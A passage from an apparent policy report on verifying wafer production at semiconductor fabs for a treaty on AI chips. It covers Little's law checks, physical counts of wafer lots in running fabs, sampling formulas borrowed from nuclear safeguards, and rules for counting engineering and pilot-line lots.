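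In 2020 FabTime, which INFICON has since acquired, published a formula for fabs that know only the cycle time of finished wafers:

WIP = start rate × cycle time × (1 + line yield)/2

The last factor assumes that scrapping is spread evenly along the line, which has the same effect as scrapping all the lost wafers at the halfway point. By this formula, a fab would have to lose a quarter of its wafers to match FabTime's earlier illustration. The example fab loses 2%, so its WIP is 10,000 × 12 × 0.99, or 118,800 wafers, and wafers stay in the line for an average of 11.88 weeks.

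FabTime thinks the exact form of the correction matters only when yields are low. That is true for running a fab, but an inspector needs more precision. The example fab's WIP would be 117,600 wafers if it scrapped the whole 2% at the first step, and 120,000 if it did so at the last. Assumed scrap timing can therefore shift the result by 1,200 wafers in either direction, so an inspector should use the dates in the scrap records instead.

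### What a hidden 1% would look like

An operator who secretly started another 100 wafers a week would have about 1,200 hidden wafers on the line at any time (100 × 11.88 = 1,188). The true work in progress (WIP) would rise to 119,988 wafers. An inspector who knew the true WIP and divided it by the 10,000 declared starts would calculate an average stay of 12.0 weeks instead of 11.9, a difference of about 20 hours.

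Five hidden wafers a week, enough for about 10,000 H100s in a year, would add 59 wafers to the line and one hour to the calculated time a wafer spends there. To recognise either change, an inspector would need a sufficiently accurate estimate of what that time should be.

### Cycle times in practice

Outsiders usually estimate cycle time from the number of mask layers, the patterned layers that make up a chip. Semiconductor Engineering reported, before 7-nanometre production began, that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and the best took 0.8. At the average rate, a chip with 70 layers would take 10 to 15 weeks. An inspector who counted 118,800 wafers and had only that estimate could conclude that the fab started roughly 8,000 to 12,000 a week.

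Newer figures leave a similar gap. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports a claim by the Japanese foundry Rapidus that 2-nanometre chips typically take 120 days, or 17 weeks. Rapidus is aiming for 50 days, and 15 for urgent lots, but it doesn't plan mass production until 2027. Fabs know their own cycle times much better than this, but they keep their targets secret, according to the Semiconductor Engineering article.

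A public simulation gives a better idea of how much cycle time varies between lots within one fab. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) models 105 groups of machines with breakdowns, maintenance and rework, but no scrap. At full load, the median lot took 2.63 times as long as it would in an otherwise empty fab, and 90% of lots took between 2.39 and 2.91 times as long. For the simulation's 44-layer product, which needs 28.7 days in an empty fab, the median comes to about 75 days, or 1.7 days per layer.

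With the same relative spread, 90% of lots in a fab with a median of 12 weeks would take between 10.9 and 13.3 weeks, a range 20 times as wide as the 0.12 weeks that a hidden 1% adds. But the law uses the average stay, and an average over a quarter's 5,000 or so lots varies far less than a single lot's time. If the lots' delays were independent, the average would be uncertain by less than 0.1%, and a 1% shift would be obvious.

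The delays are not independent, because lots share the same queues and one broken machine can hold up hundreds of them. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* recommends dividing a record into periods and using the differences between their averages to estimate the uncertainty of the overall average. When wafers stay for 12 weeks, the periods need to be at least that long to be reasonably independent, so a year provides about four. If the quarterly averages typically varied by 2%, the average for the year would be uncertain by about 1%, as much as the hidden stream adds.

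It is hard to tell from public data whether real quarterly averages vary by more than 2%, but two studies of working fabs suggest that predicting them to within 1% would be difficult. In *Using Static Capacity Modeling and Queuing Theory Equations*, Schelasin (2011) used the history of a National Semiconductor fab to predict its weekly cycle times. Over 17 weeks the predictions for four technologies were mostly good. They failed three times when the fab was temporarily short of work, and again when staff began to manage one technology differently. An inspector would probably know less about such changes than a company engineer.

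The other study, INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs*, used 18 months of factory data, or about 2,200 weekly observations of different types of equipment. Variation in processing time was the factor most closely related to cycle time, but the correlation was only 0.13, which on its own accounts for less than 2% of the variation in cycle time. The relationship was much stronger for some types of equipment, and several factors together would explain more, but INFICON still concluded that its model was missing important influences.

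### Would hidden wafers slow the declared ones?

Hidden lots also compete for machines, so they can lengthen the time every other lot spends in the fab (its cycle time). Chance and Robinson (2000) write in *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* that cycle time in most fabs begins to rise rapidly once loading exceeds about 85% of capacity. Planners therefore typically leave about 15% of machine time idle.

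Kalir and Rozen (2018), in *Optimizing Starts for Capacity, Velocity, and Output During the Ramp-Up Period*, give an approximate formula for the effect:

cycle time = T + V × T × ρ/(1 − ρ)

T is the processing time, V measures variability and ρ is the share of the bottleneck's capacity in use. In their numerical example, T is 8 weeks and V is 0.12, taken from real fab data. When ρ is 80%, the cycle time is 11.8 weeks, and 1% more starts would raise it to 12.0 weeks. When ρ is 90%, the same increase would raise it from 16.6 to 17.6 weeks. In a crowded fab, hidden starts could therefore have a much larger effect by adding congestion than by adding wafers.

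An operator could prevent this slowdown by declaring 9,900 starts and hiding 100, so that the total load stayed at 10,000. Even if the operator didn't do this, the slowdown would have many innocent explanations. INFICON lists common ways fabs accept longer cycle times to save money, such as buying fewer spare parts or switching off machines during a quiet period. If a fab has two machines for a step and idles one, the time lots spend at that step can double. An unexplained slowdown would be a reason to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence of cheating. The declared lots' records would still satisfy Little's law, because those lots would really have taken longer.

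### Ramps, product mix, priority and holds

New fabs increase their starts in steps, and nothing comes out until the first wafers have gone through the whole line. Kalir and Rozen describe a fab that adds 1,000 starts a week every four weeks until it reaches 10,000. If each wafer spends 12 weeks on the line and scrap is negligible, the line holds 24,000 wafers after the first 12 weeks, when the fab is starting 3,000 a week. Dividing the wafers on the line by the weekly starts gives eight weeks instead of 12. An inspector can avoid this error by adding up the starts of the previous 12 weeks or by using the age correction.

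But cycle time changes during a ramp. Semiconductor Engineering reports that it falls as a process matures, while Kalir and Rozen show that it rises as the fab fills up. They also calculate that their example fab would produce the most in its first year if it started only about 80% of the wafers its bottleneck could handle. A new fab that declares fewer starts than its machines allow may therefore be following a sensible plan.

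A change in product mix can have the same effect as hidden wafers. If both products in the simulation by Hassoun and colleagues take 2.63 times their minimum time, the 44-layer product needs 10.8 weeks and the 30-layer product 6.4. Moving less than 3% of starts from the 30-layer product to the 44-layer one would raise the average time wafers spend in the fab by 0.12 weeks. As Little shows, his law also holds for each class of items separately, so an inspector can remove this effect by checking each product on its own. The operator would then have to reveal how many wafers of each product it makes, which its customers may consider confidential.

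Priority lots, which the industry calls hot lots, are also consistent with the law, but they change the averages. They make up 2.5% of lots in the simulation, and the fastest take hardly longer than they would in an empty fab. At that speed, a hot lot in the example fab would finish in about 4.6 weeks. An operator who gave all hidden lots this priority would have about 450 hidden wafers on the line instead of 1,200. The declared lots would wait longer, much as ordinary lots do when an honest fab accepts too many urgent orders.

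Lots on hold are more troublesome because they can violate the law's conditions. Little and Graves describe a shop that always has 100 dolls in stock and sells about two a week, which suggests that a doll stays 50 weeks. But customers dislike dolls with mauve hats, so these accumulate on the shelves while the others spend less and less time there. The stock stays constant but its average age keeps rising, and 50 weeks is wrong for both kinds of doll.

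Wafers on hold can accumulate in the same way. If 1,000 of the example fab's 118,800 wafers stay on hold for a whole quarter, dividing WIP by starts still gives 11.88 weeks, although the wafers that leave have stayed only 11.78 weeks on average. That difference is nearly as large as the one a hidden 1% would make. The age correction removes it, because the 1,000 wafers add 13,000 wafer-weeks to the total age of the closing WIP. The correction works only if the fab includes time on hold when it reports how long wafers stayed, and FabTime warns readers not to leave that time out.

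### What the check can expose

The law is therefore a poor way to detect false reports when only rough totals are available. An operator could report an average stay of 12.0 weeks instead of 11.9, and nobody outside the fab could contradict it. The check becomes exact if there is a start and end date for every wafer, because an inspector can then test whether the fab's figures agree with one another without knowing what the cycle time should have been.

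It can then reveal falsification that is careless or incomplete. The table shows what happens if the fab starts 100 hidden wafers a week and the operator alters different parts of the records:

| Where the operator leaves out the hidden wafers | Recorded starts per week | Recorded average stay, in weeks | WIP according to the law | Recorded WIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts only | 10,000 | 11.88 | 118,800 | 119,988 | 1,188 |
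| WIP only | 10,100 | 11.88 | 119,988 | 118,800 | −1,188 |
| Everywhere | 10,000 | 11.88 | 118,800 | 118,800 | 0 |

Mistakes like those in the first two rows are plausible when different departments compile the figures, or when an operator starts cheating after it has already submitted some reports.

The check also works against overstated starts. FabTime tells a story, which it calls "probably highly exaggerated", about a fab that judged its staff by the number of wafers they started. Someone later found many blank wafers above the ceiling tiles. Such wafers would never finish, so their age in the records would keep increasing. A fab might have a similar motive to inflate its starts if a treaty based its future quota on past production.

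Falsification is also harder because starts in one quarter largely determine output in the next. If the example fab declares 130,000 starts and scraps the usual 2%, inspectors should expect about 127,400 finished wafers, beginning 12 weeks after the first start. If the fab also had 1,300 hidden starts, about 128,700 wafers would come out. The operator would have to either hide the extra output or report it, claim that line yield had improved to 99%, and halve the recorded scrap to match. A false figure in January's report therefore limits what the operator can plausibly report in April, provided that the treaty doesn't allow unannounced revisions to earlier reports.

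Inspectors could strengthen this link by following particular lots. Little and Graves suggest marking a group of items and recording when each one enters and leaves the line, ignoring everything else. The number of marked items on the line starts and ends at zero, so Little's law is exact for the group even if the rest of the factory is changing. In a fab, an inspector could select every lot started in a randomly chosen week, about 400 of them, and a few months later ask the operator to show whether each wafer was finished, scrapped or still on the line. The operator could not explain a gap by citing general delays. But the inspector could select only from lots that the operator had declared.

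### Consistent false books

An operator can defeat the check completely by leaving the hidden wafers out of every record. Little proved that the law holds for each class separately, so the declared figures still agree when the hidden ones are removed. At 11.88 weeks per wafer, 10,000 declared starts a week give 118,800 wafers in progress, and 100 hidden starts a week give 1,188. The declared records would balance just as well with 5,000 hidden starts a week.

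Producing such books may not take much work. FabTime says its reporting software lets ordinary users filter a list of lots by owner or priority. If hidden lots had their own owner code, an operator could use a similar filter to exclude them from the reports of starts, WIP, scrap and output. Inspectors with direct access to the database would be harder to deceive, because the operator would have to keep the hidden lots in a separate system or delete them from the original one.

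Hidden lots would still use machine time. If the operator also deleted them from the machine logs, declared lots would sometimes appear to be waiting in front of an idle machine. Honest fabs have this kind of idle time too, for example when nobody is free to load the machine. INFICON's software has a standard category for it, "standby-WIP-waiting". An inspector would have to show that a fab had too much of this idle time, which again requires knowing what is normal.

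False books can agree with one another, so detecting them requires at least one figure from outside the operator's records. If inspectors counted the wafers on the line themselves and found 119,988 where the books listed 118,800, they would know that 1,188 were undeclared, even without knowing the fab's normal cycle time.

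## Can inspectors count the wafers inside a running fab?

Inspectors could count the wafers on the line directly, but the wafers rarely stay in one place for long. In the example fab, the 118,800 declared wafers fill 4,752 lots if every lot is full, and a hidden stream of 1% adds about 48 more lots. At about 12 steps per lot per day, the fab completes about 57,000 steps a day, or nearly 40 a minute. If half of these steps end with a trip to another machine, about 20 FOUPs leave a machine every minute.

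### Where the wafers are

Most lots are waiting at any given moment. In the simulation by Hassoun and colleagues, the median lot spent about 62% of its time in queues. At that ratio, roughly 2,900 of the example fab's declared lots would be waiting and 1,800 would be in machines or in transit.

Waiting FOUPs sit in automated storage units called stockers, on shelves beside the overhead track, or on the machines' load ports. They are easy to find, but to identify the wafers inside, an inspector has to put the FOUP on a machine that can open it without contaminating them.

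While a machine works on a lot, some of the wafers are inside it and the rest are in the FOUP on the load port. An inspector who looked into that FOUP might count 21 wafers from a lot of 25, although none was missing. A furnace can hold the wafers from several lots at once for hours, leaving their FOUPs empty. Some steps also require wafers to move to a different FOUP. *Design and Implementation of In-Process FOUP Exchange in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yang and Lee, 2009) describes long waits for the machines that make the exchange.

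The simplest way to count all this would be to stop the line. In a one-day stop, the example fab would lose about 1,400 finished wafers, more than five times the 260 needed for 10,000 H100s. In a week, the time a large nuclear plant needs for its inventory, it would lose 9,800. A fab running at full capacity could not catch up later, because its busiest machines have no spare hours. Some wafers would also spoil, since certain steps have to follow each other within hours. Operators would probably accept such a stop once a year at most, which would leave about 40 weeks in which hidden wafers could start and finish between counts.

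### FOUPs that move during the count

If the line keeps running, inspectors face a cut-off problem because FOUPs move during the count. Suppose they count stocker A at 2:00 and stocker B at 2:20. A FOUP that travels from A to B at 2:10 is counted twice, and one that travels from B to A is missed. About 400 FOUPs would start a move during those 20 minutes, and a few dozen uncorrected errors would be enough to hide 48 undeclared lots or falsely suggest that they exist. An operator who knew the inspectors' route could also keep hidden lots out of the count by moving them from uncounted areas to areas already counted.

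Inspectors can correct for double counting if they record each wafer's code instead of a total, because a code recorded twice still refers to one wafer. In nuclear plants, the IAEA handbook has the counting team put a label of a different colour on each item it has counted. A label on a FOUP would be less reliable, because the wafers may leave that box before the count ends.

A Chinese training text for auditors recommends that businesses that cannot halt production set up a separate transition area. Before the count, staff move the goods they expect to need into this area, and during the count they leave new arrivals there, so that nobody counts anything twice. A fab could do this in its store of blank wafers and at its exit, but could hardly do it on the line, where everything is in use. The text also tells auditors to note the last document number issued before the count. Inspectors could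 likewise note the last start, scrap and closing transactions to know which wafers entered or left afterwards.

### A frozen snapshot of the records

One way to deal with the movement is to fix the records at a single moment and then check them against the floor:

1. Inspectors arrive without notice, post someone at each exit and each bridge to another building, and choose a moment, say 9:00.
2. The operator copies the MES list of open lots as of 9:00, with each lot's position, its current step and its wafer codes. The inspectors take their own copy at once.
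3. They compare the total with what the fab has declared. If the MES lists 4,800 lots and the declaration 4,752, they already have a discrepancy to investigate.
4. They choose places in the fab at random, go there, and read the codes of the wafers they find.
5. They look up those codes in the copy and use the movement log to explain why a lot is no longer where it was at 9:00.

The inspectors need their own copy of the list because the operator could otherwise add an unlisted wafer lot to it after the inspectors had found that lot. Older fraud guidance from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, suggests keeping copies of count sheets for the same reason.

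Between 9:00 and 17:00 the fab will start about 480 more wafers, or 19 lots. Any lot missing from the copy could be one of these, but only if it has completed just its first few steps. Wafers that already carry 20 patterned layers were in production long before 9:00.

Checking positions is as important as checking codes, because an operator could mark hidden wafers with the codes of a declared lot, and the codes on both lots would then match the list. The list gives only one position for each lot, so if it places the lot in a stocker but inspectors find it at an etching machine, with no recorded move between the two, they can check the stocker for a second lot.

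A station that read codes at 3,000 wafers a day would need 12 minutes for a full lot and about 40 days for the whole line. Ten stations would still take four days, so a sample is more practical than a full count. That speed is taken from *FOA* (Akomer, 2024), a talk for the machine maker Microtronic, which describes a machine that inspects wafers and shuffles their order in the box at the same time. Fabs shuffle wafers at several points on the line because a fault that follows a particular slot order helps them find the machine that caused it. Slot numbers in the snapshot may therefore soon be out of date, but the shuffling also means that fabs already have stations that handle wafers one by one.

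### A rolling count by zone

Inspectors could also divide the fab into eight zones and count one each night. The accounting firm RSM recommends pairing rolling counts with continuously updated stock records, which an automated fab has. But unlike most goods in a warehouse, lots in a fab move between counts, so inspectors could miss some or count them twice.

If the lots mixed thoroughly between nights, each would have a one-in-eight chance of being in the inspected zone on any given night. The eight counts would add up to about the right total, on average, but inspectors would have missed 34% of the lots and counted 26% more than once, so a correct total would prove very little. Comparing codes works better, because inspectors would find about 32 of the 48 hidden lots and see that none was on the list. The operator could try to steer hidden lots away from the zone, so inspectors should choose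 it at random each night and not announce it.

Another option is to give each zone its own account and record every crossing. In *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide from the nuclear fuel company Westinghouse, Coleman (2023) explains that smaller areas and shorter periods help show where and when a discrepancy arose, but that the administrative burden quickly becomes prohibitive. With thousands of crossings a day, a fab would reach that point sooner than a fuel plant. Some US fuel plants draw up one site-wide balance for their regulator and use smaller areas internally, which seems a sensible model for a fab too.

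Inspectors could also stay in the lithography area and read the code on every wafer that comes through. A wafer with 70 patterned layers and a 12-week cycle time returns there every 1.2 days on average, so in a week inspectors would see nearly all the moving lots, most of them several times. The operator could hold back hidden lots for that week, but a random check of storage could find them. Inspectors would also need to search separately for declared lots on hold, since those would not pass through lithography either.

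### Continuous readings from equipment

Storage and transport equipment already reports FOUP movements to the fab's software. SEMI describes SECS/GEM as the industry's standard protocol for exchanging data between a machine and the factory's host computer. If inspectors received these messages directly from the equipment, they could track FOUP locations with a delay of no more than a few moments. Cut-off errors would largely disappear because every departure and arrival would be timestamped.

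However, these readings mostly track the boxes rather than the wafers inside them. A FOUP that the system lists as empty could hold 25 hidden wafers, and nobody would know until a machine opened it and sensed its slots. Staff can also carry a FOUP by hand, without any vehicle reporting a move. And because the operator maintains the equipment, it could filter out messages about certain FOUPs before they reached the inspectors. The inspectors' own cameras would be harder to fool, but the operator might object that they revealed its process.

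Continuous readings are most useful for showing inspectors where to look. If the data show a FOUP entering a stocker and never leaving, an inspector can open that stocker and check.

### How many lots to examine

The IAEA formula for checking cans of plutonium also works for lots:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of lots to examine, N is the number on the line, d is the number of undeclared lots among them, and β is the accepted chance of missing all the undeclared lots. If inspectors examine a random fraction n/N of the lots, they miss any particular undeclared lot with probability 1 − n/N, and all d of them with probability about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

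In the example fab, N is 4,800 and d is 48. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05, and 0.05^(1/48) is about 0.9395. The inspectors therefore need to examine about 290 lots, or 6% of the line. One station reading 3,000 wafers a day would take two and a half days, and three would take less than a day. Each lot would be delayed by 12 minutes plus the trip to the station, which is small in a 12-week process.

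Smaller diversions require much larger samples:

| Undeclared production | Undeclared lots on the line | Lots to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of starts every week | 48 | 290 |
| 0.5% of starts every week | 24 | 560 |
| 260 wafers in one batch | 11 | 1,140 |
| Five wafers a week, in full lots | 2 | 3,690 |

The last two rows both amount to 260 wafers a year, the goal suggested earlier for H100s. A determined inspection could detect the batch, but to detect the slow stream, inspectors would have to open more than three-quarters of the lots in the fab.

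Frequent smaller visits are better at catching the slow stream. If inspectors examined 290 lots every month and two hidden lots were on the line each time, each visit would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one, and a year of visits about 78%. Each visit to a fab is a new chance to find a hidden lot, whereas more frequent material balances at a bulk nuclear plant may not help against a slow loss, because measurement error obscures every balance.

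The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every undeclared lot they examine. If they missed one in five because of copied codes, the chance of detection with 290 lots would fall from 95% to about 91%. They also have to read every wafer in the box, because an operator could put single hidden wafers in slots left empty by scrapped wafers in declared lots, and the FOUP's own identifier would look normal. Scattering wafers this way is risky if inspectors do read them all, since with 1,200 hidden wafers spread over 1,200 lots, they would probably find one within the first dozen lots.

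A clean sample doesn't prove that the fab has no hidden lots. The IAEA (1982) points out in its statistical manual that sampling error disappears only if inspectors include every item. If inspectors sample 290 lots and find nothing, that is good evidence that the fab isn't hiding 48 lots, but almost no evidence that it isn't hiding two.

### From the floor to the books

Inspectors have to draw their sample from the lots on the floor because the operator's list omits the 48 hidden lots. If they asked to see 290 lots from the list, or even all 4,752, the operator could show them every one without revealing a hidden lot.

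Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* describes how auditors do test counts in both directions, from the count records to the stock and from the stock to the records. According to aCOWtancy, a study site for accountancy students, going from records to stock tests whether the listed goods exist, and going from stock to records tests whether the list is complete.

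The IAEA's physical inventory verification starts from the operator's list, which suits a search for missing plutonium. If a treaty copied this procedure unchanged for fabs, inspectors would never check for wafer lots left off the list.

Without a list of lots, inspectors can still choose lots at random by sampling from a list of places where a lot could be. Suppose the fab has 10,000 positions where a FOUP could stand, including shelves, load ports and vehicles. For the same 95% chance, inspectors would have to check about 605 of these (6%), and would find product lots in about 290. They would need to look at each chosen position even if the stocker's software reported it as empty, because an operator hiding a lot would want the position to appear empty.

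A floor sample has the opposite weakness, because it cannot include lots that have been removed. A thorough inspection therefore needs a second sample, drawn from the list. Checking another 290 lots this way would give a 95% chance of detecting the removal of 48 listed lots.

### Places that inspectors cannot reach

All these figures assume inspectors can reach every place a lot could be. If half of the 48 hidden lots were in a room they could not enter, the chance of detection from examining 290 lots would fall from 95% to about 78%. If all 48 were there, the chance would be zero, however many lots the inspectors examined elsewhere.

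Such a place could be a maintenance room, the service floor under the cleanroom, a development area or the building at the other end of a wafer bridge. The operator may have a genuine commercial reason for keeping outsiders out of some of them. In those cases, inspectors could monitor the entrance and treat every wafer that passed through it as a transfer to another account, but they would need to know what was inside when monitoring began.

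Wafers inside machines are less of a problem, because inspectors can include machines in their sample, wait for the wafers to come out and then read their codes. Inspectors would also have to dress and move as the fab's staff do, to keep dust off the wafers.

A greater difficulty is that the operator could move hidden lots quickly. At 20 departures a minute, moving 48 FOUPs would take less than three minutes of the transport system's normal capacity. If the operator learned of the inspectors when they arrived at the gate, it might clear the hidden lots out of the accessible area before the inspectors reached the cleanroom. Continuous readings would help, because inspectors could look for an unusual burst of moves between their arrival and the snapshot.

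### Other stock that cannot be stopped

A nuclear reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings, and nobody can count the fuel in its core while it runs. According to the IAEA, inspectors still verify the site's other fuel, but for the core they rely on a seal and the operator's record of how it was loaded. They check the core fuel when the operator next opens the reactor. This works because the contents do not change while the core is sealed. In a fab, only stock that is not moving is comparable, such as lots on a long hold or blank wafers in the store. Inspectors could seal this stock and leave it out of later counts until the operator needed it.

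Plants that handle plutonium or uranium in bulk are more like a fab, since the material keeps moving. The IAEA handbook allows an inventory to be taken after a complete clean-out of the equipment, after a partial one, or during production with no down time. Near-real-time accountancy repeats the last kind often, using instruments in the tanks. Instruments can't reach all of the material. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos training manual, includes methods for estimating the rest, such as subtracting what has come out of a process from what went in.

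Such an estimate cannot reveal a loss inside the process, because it assumes that whatever has not come out is still there. A fab inspector could make the same mistake by reasoning that if 25 wafers entered a machine and 20 came out, five must be inside. But wafers usually leave a machine within hours, so the inspector can wait and count them. Inspectors would benefit from taking frequent readings, as in near-real-time accountancy, but they would have little need for its statistics on measurement error because wafers have individual codes.

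Financial auditors have long dealt with businesses that keep running during a count. The PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the US standard for auditing inventories, allows an audit without a full count on one day if the company keeps good running records and regularly compares them with physical counts. The auditor can then observe those counts during the year or after it ends. The company may also use statistical sampling if the results are substantially the same as those of a complete count. The auditor must always make or observe some physical counts, rather than test only the records, and must test the transactions between the count and the date of the accounts. Inspectors would use the same kind of transaction test to connect a lot they found at 17:00 with a snapshot from 9:00.

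These rules apply to chip makers listed in the United States, such as Intel, so their auditors must already have some way of checking wafers in process. Published descriptions of their methods are hard to find. Auditors are also usually concerned with overstated stock, which makes a company look more profitable, whereas a government evading a treaty would leave wafers out of its records.

*Improving the Inventory Accuracy for a Fabless IC Design House* (Yeh and Chang, 2012) describes the closest published case, a chip designer with no fab that stored its raw materials, part-finished goods and finished products with its contract manufacturers. The company did a full count at every manufacturer each year, but its records did not stay accurate. The likely causes included the long gap between counts, manual handling, returned goods and rework. Yeh and Chang report that a new counting schedule,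 stricter control of withdrawals and partly automated counting solved the problem. The company was looking for honest mistakes, and its manufacturers had no reason to hide anything.

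## How should engineering lots, pilot lines and shared wafers be counted?

The counts described so far cover wafers that a fab makes to fill orders. Every fab also runs wafers to develop a process, correct a fault or try out a design. Unlike the test and dummy wafers that only serve the machines, some of these carry working chips, so a treaty needs a rule for them.

### Between experiment and production

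Staff run engineering lots to develop or correct a process or a design. *Integrated Planning of Production and Engineering Activities in Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ziarnetzky, Mönch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four types. Lots for developing a product go through every step of the route, some more slowly than usual. Lots for developing a technology go through only selected steps, such as those that build the metal wiring. Lots that check an existing machine, and lots that try out a new one, go no further than their second visit to lithography. A wafer that stops so early cannot contain a working processor, so inspectors need to know how far each engineering lot is supposed to go.

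Other lots are partly experiment and partly production. An engineer who wants to test a longer etch might apply it to 12 of the 25 wafers in a lot and process the other 13 as usual. If the change does no harm, the company can sell chips from all 25.

A new fab begins with "first silicon", also called a qualification run or pilot run. The OECD defines this as the initial wafers that go through the full production flow to check that the equipment and processes work together. Some customers then order wafers before the fab has finished showing that the process meets its yield and reliability targets, a practice the industry calls risk production. These wafers carry real designs, and the customers can use the chips that work. The OECD treats a fab as "in production" from first silicon. A treaty should start its account there too, because first-silicon wafers go through every step needed to make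 a chip.

Research and pilot lines make up 145 of the OECD's 1,433 fabs, or about a tenth, but probably start a much smaller share of wafers. Even a small line can matter, though. A pilot line capable of making advanced chips that started only 100 wafers a week would start 5,200 a year, enough for nearly 200,000 H100s at 38 working dies per wafer.

A development fab may also be a production fab, so a treaty that exempted development fabs could also exempt production. *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi, 1999) describes six months at D2, the smaller of Intel's two development fabs. D2 was developing new flash memory while also making Pentium II processors for sale on the same lines, and 75% of its people had done production work the year before. Intel ran both together to develop its processes under realistic conditions, and the extra wafers reduced D2's cost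 per wafer.

### How much of a fab's work is engineering?

Ziarnetzky and colleagues write that engineering lots can use up to 30% of a fab's capacity. Hassoun and colleagues write that they can make up to a third of the lots in process. Both figures are upper limits, and they rely partly on the same earlier research, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

A treaty would need a share of wafer starts, and neither figure measures that. Engineering lots are often small. If a third of a fab's lots were engineering lots of five wafers each and the rest were full lots of 25, the engineering lots would hold only 9% of the wafers.

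Capacity is an equally poor guide, because an experiment can occupy a machine for much longer than ordinary production does. Manda and Uzsoy (2019), in *Optimizing Engineering and Production Lots During Product Transitions in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, assume that an engineering lot takes 800 minutes on average and a production lot takes 80. At that ratio, engineering lots could take up 30% of the machine time in use while making up only 4% of the lots. Their simulation has a single machine, so the ratio is only an illustration. Conversely, a lot that stops after a few steps counts as a full start but uses little machine time.

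The share of wafer starts used for engineering lots is almost certainly highest when a fab or a product is new. During first silicon, every wafer is a qualification wafer. Manda and Uzsoy assume that a new product interrupts production once every ten lots, compared with once every 50 for a mature one. They also assume that one engineering lot does 10 to 40 times as much to prevent these interruptions as one production lot. If the real ratio is close to that, a company has a strong reason to run many engineering lots early in a ramp and few later. A treaty that exempted a fixed percentage of starts would then exempt too few at a new fab and too many at a mature one.

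### What a blanket exemption would allow

If a treaty exempted all engineering wafers and the operator of the example fab labeled 2% of its starts as engineering wafers, 10,400 wafers a year would be exempt. At 38 working dies each, they could supply about 395,000 H100s, nearly 40 times the 10,000 suggested earlier as a detection goal.

One objection is that most engineering wafers would yield far fewer chips than this, or none. Some never finish the route. Manda and Uzsoy treat engineering lots as producing nothing a company can sell, and according to FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2006), development lots typically start with poor yields.

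Yields before mass production are not always poor, however. Wccftech mentions an earlier report that TSMC achieved 60% in trial production of its 2-nanometre process. That figure is hard to interpret without the die size. If the die measured 100 square millimetres, the simple yield formula implies about 0.51 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, only 1.6% of H100-sized dies would work, or about one per wafer. Even at that yield, 10,400 wafers would supply about 10,000 working dies, enough to reach the detection goal.

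The objection also assumes that the exempt wafers are real experiments. An operator who wanted undeclared chips could run a proven process, with normal yield, and record the lots as engineering work. Ziarnetzky and colleagues assume in their model that engineering lots can't be sold, but only for simplicity. They note that real supply chains include saleable samples, so even honest companies get usable chips from some of these lots.

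An engineering label would also make unusual processing look normal. FabTime describes development lots as small, sometimes a single wafer, and subject to holds, splits, merges and non-standard steps. Fabs often move them to the front of the queue. At D2 in 1998, lots with the priority given to most development work could not wait more than six hours at a step. Inspectors would therefore expect altered routes and unusually quick passage in a development lot, though they might treat either as a warning sign in a production lot.

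### Count everything, or exempt some of it?

The safest rule is to count every wafer from its start and record its purpose. That record would help inspectors interpret the wafer's history but would never remove the wafer from the balance. Recording the purpose should add little work, because the MES already tracks engineering lots, and FabTime describes owner codes such as "mfg", "eng" and "dev". But some fabs use the same owner codes for development and production, so a treaty would have to define the categories itself.

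For each engineering lot, the fab could declare the number of wafers, the last step it intends to perform and the area of each die. It would not have to reveal the recipes it was testing. To continue past the declared last step, the fab would first have to amend the entry. Inspectors could check these declarations against wafers on the factory floor. For example, a wafer from a machine test should have only a layer or two, so a wafer with that label and 40 layers would be mislabeled.

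Companies might still object that the list revealed how intensively they were working on a new process. In response, a treaty could exempt engineering wafers up to a yearly ceiling, but a useful ceiling is hard to set. A ceiling of 260 wafers per fab would let a country with five such fabs make about 50,000 H100s a year. A ceiling of one full lot would allow only about 950, but the fab would still have to declare nearly all of the 10,400 engineering wafers in the example.

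D2's experience shows how such a ceiling can fail. The fab limited the number of experimental wafers on the line at one time, but did not count lots on "long term hold". Engineers could put some lots on hold, start new experiments, and later return the old lots to the line. Rastogi calls the policy a loophole, but one that may have been necessary. The people using it only wanted to run more experiments, whereas a government seeking undeclared chips would have a stronger motive to look for similar gaps.

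If a treaty does allow exemptions, fabs could track them using a method from nuclear accounting. The IAEA can exempt nuclear material because of its use or because the quantity is small, and the exemption is recorded as a decrease in the inventory. If safeguards later apply to the material again, the operator records an increase, called a de-exemption. A fab could likewise record a decrease when it exempted a wafer for an experiment, and an increase if it later decided to sell the chips. At D2, this would have required one entry each time a lot went on long-term hold and another when it came back.

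The IAEA also has a lighter arrangement for sites that hold little nuclear material. It does not class a site as a facility if it customarily uses one effective kilogram or less, a unit that adjusts the weight of uranium for its enrichment. Several such sites can share one "catch-all" balance area, which keeps them in the accounts without a separate balance for each. A similar arrangement would suit university cleanrooms and pilot lines that lack the equipment to make advanced chips, but not an advanced pilot line with 100 starts a week, whose output could be large enough to matter within a month.

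Another option is to count engineering wafers and require the fab to destroy them after testing. The example fab would have to destroy 200 a week, which inspectors could watch in an afternoon. The standard for destruction could be modeled on the IAEA's category of "measured discard", which covers only material that the operator has measured and disposed of in a way that makes it unsuitable for further nuclear use. To meet an equivalent standard for chips, the fab would have to crush or grind the wafers, because breaking them in half would leave most of the dies intact.

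Engineers sometimes need to keep a wafer for months, for instance to compare it with a later failure. Such wafers could go into a storage account like the one suggested earlier for scrap. The IAEA's rules for retained waste also let material return to the inventory, with another entry to record the return. A fab that did the same could put a stored wafer back into production without creating an unexplained surplus.

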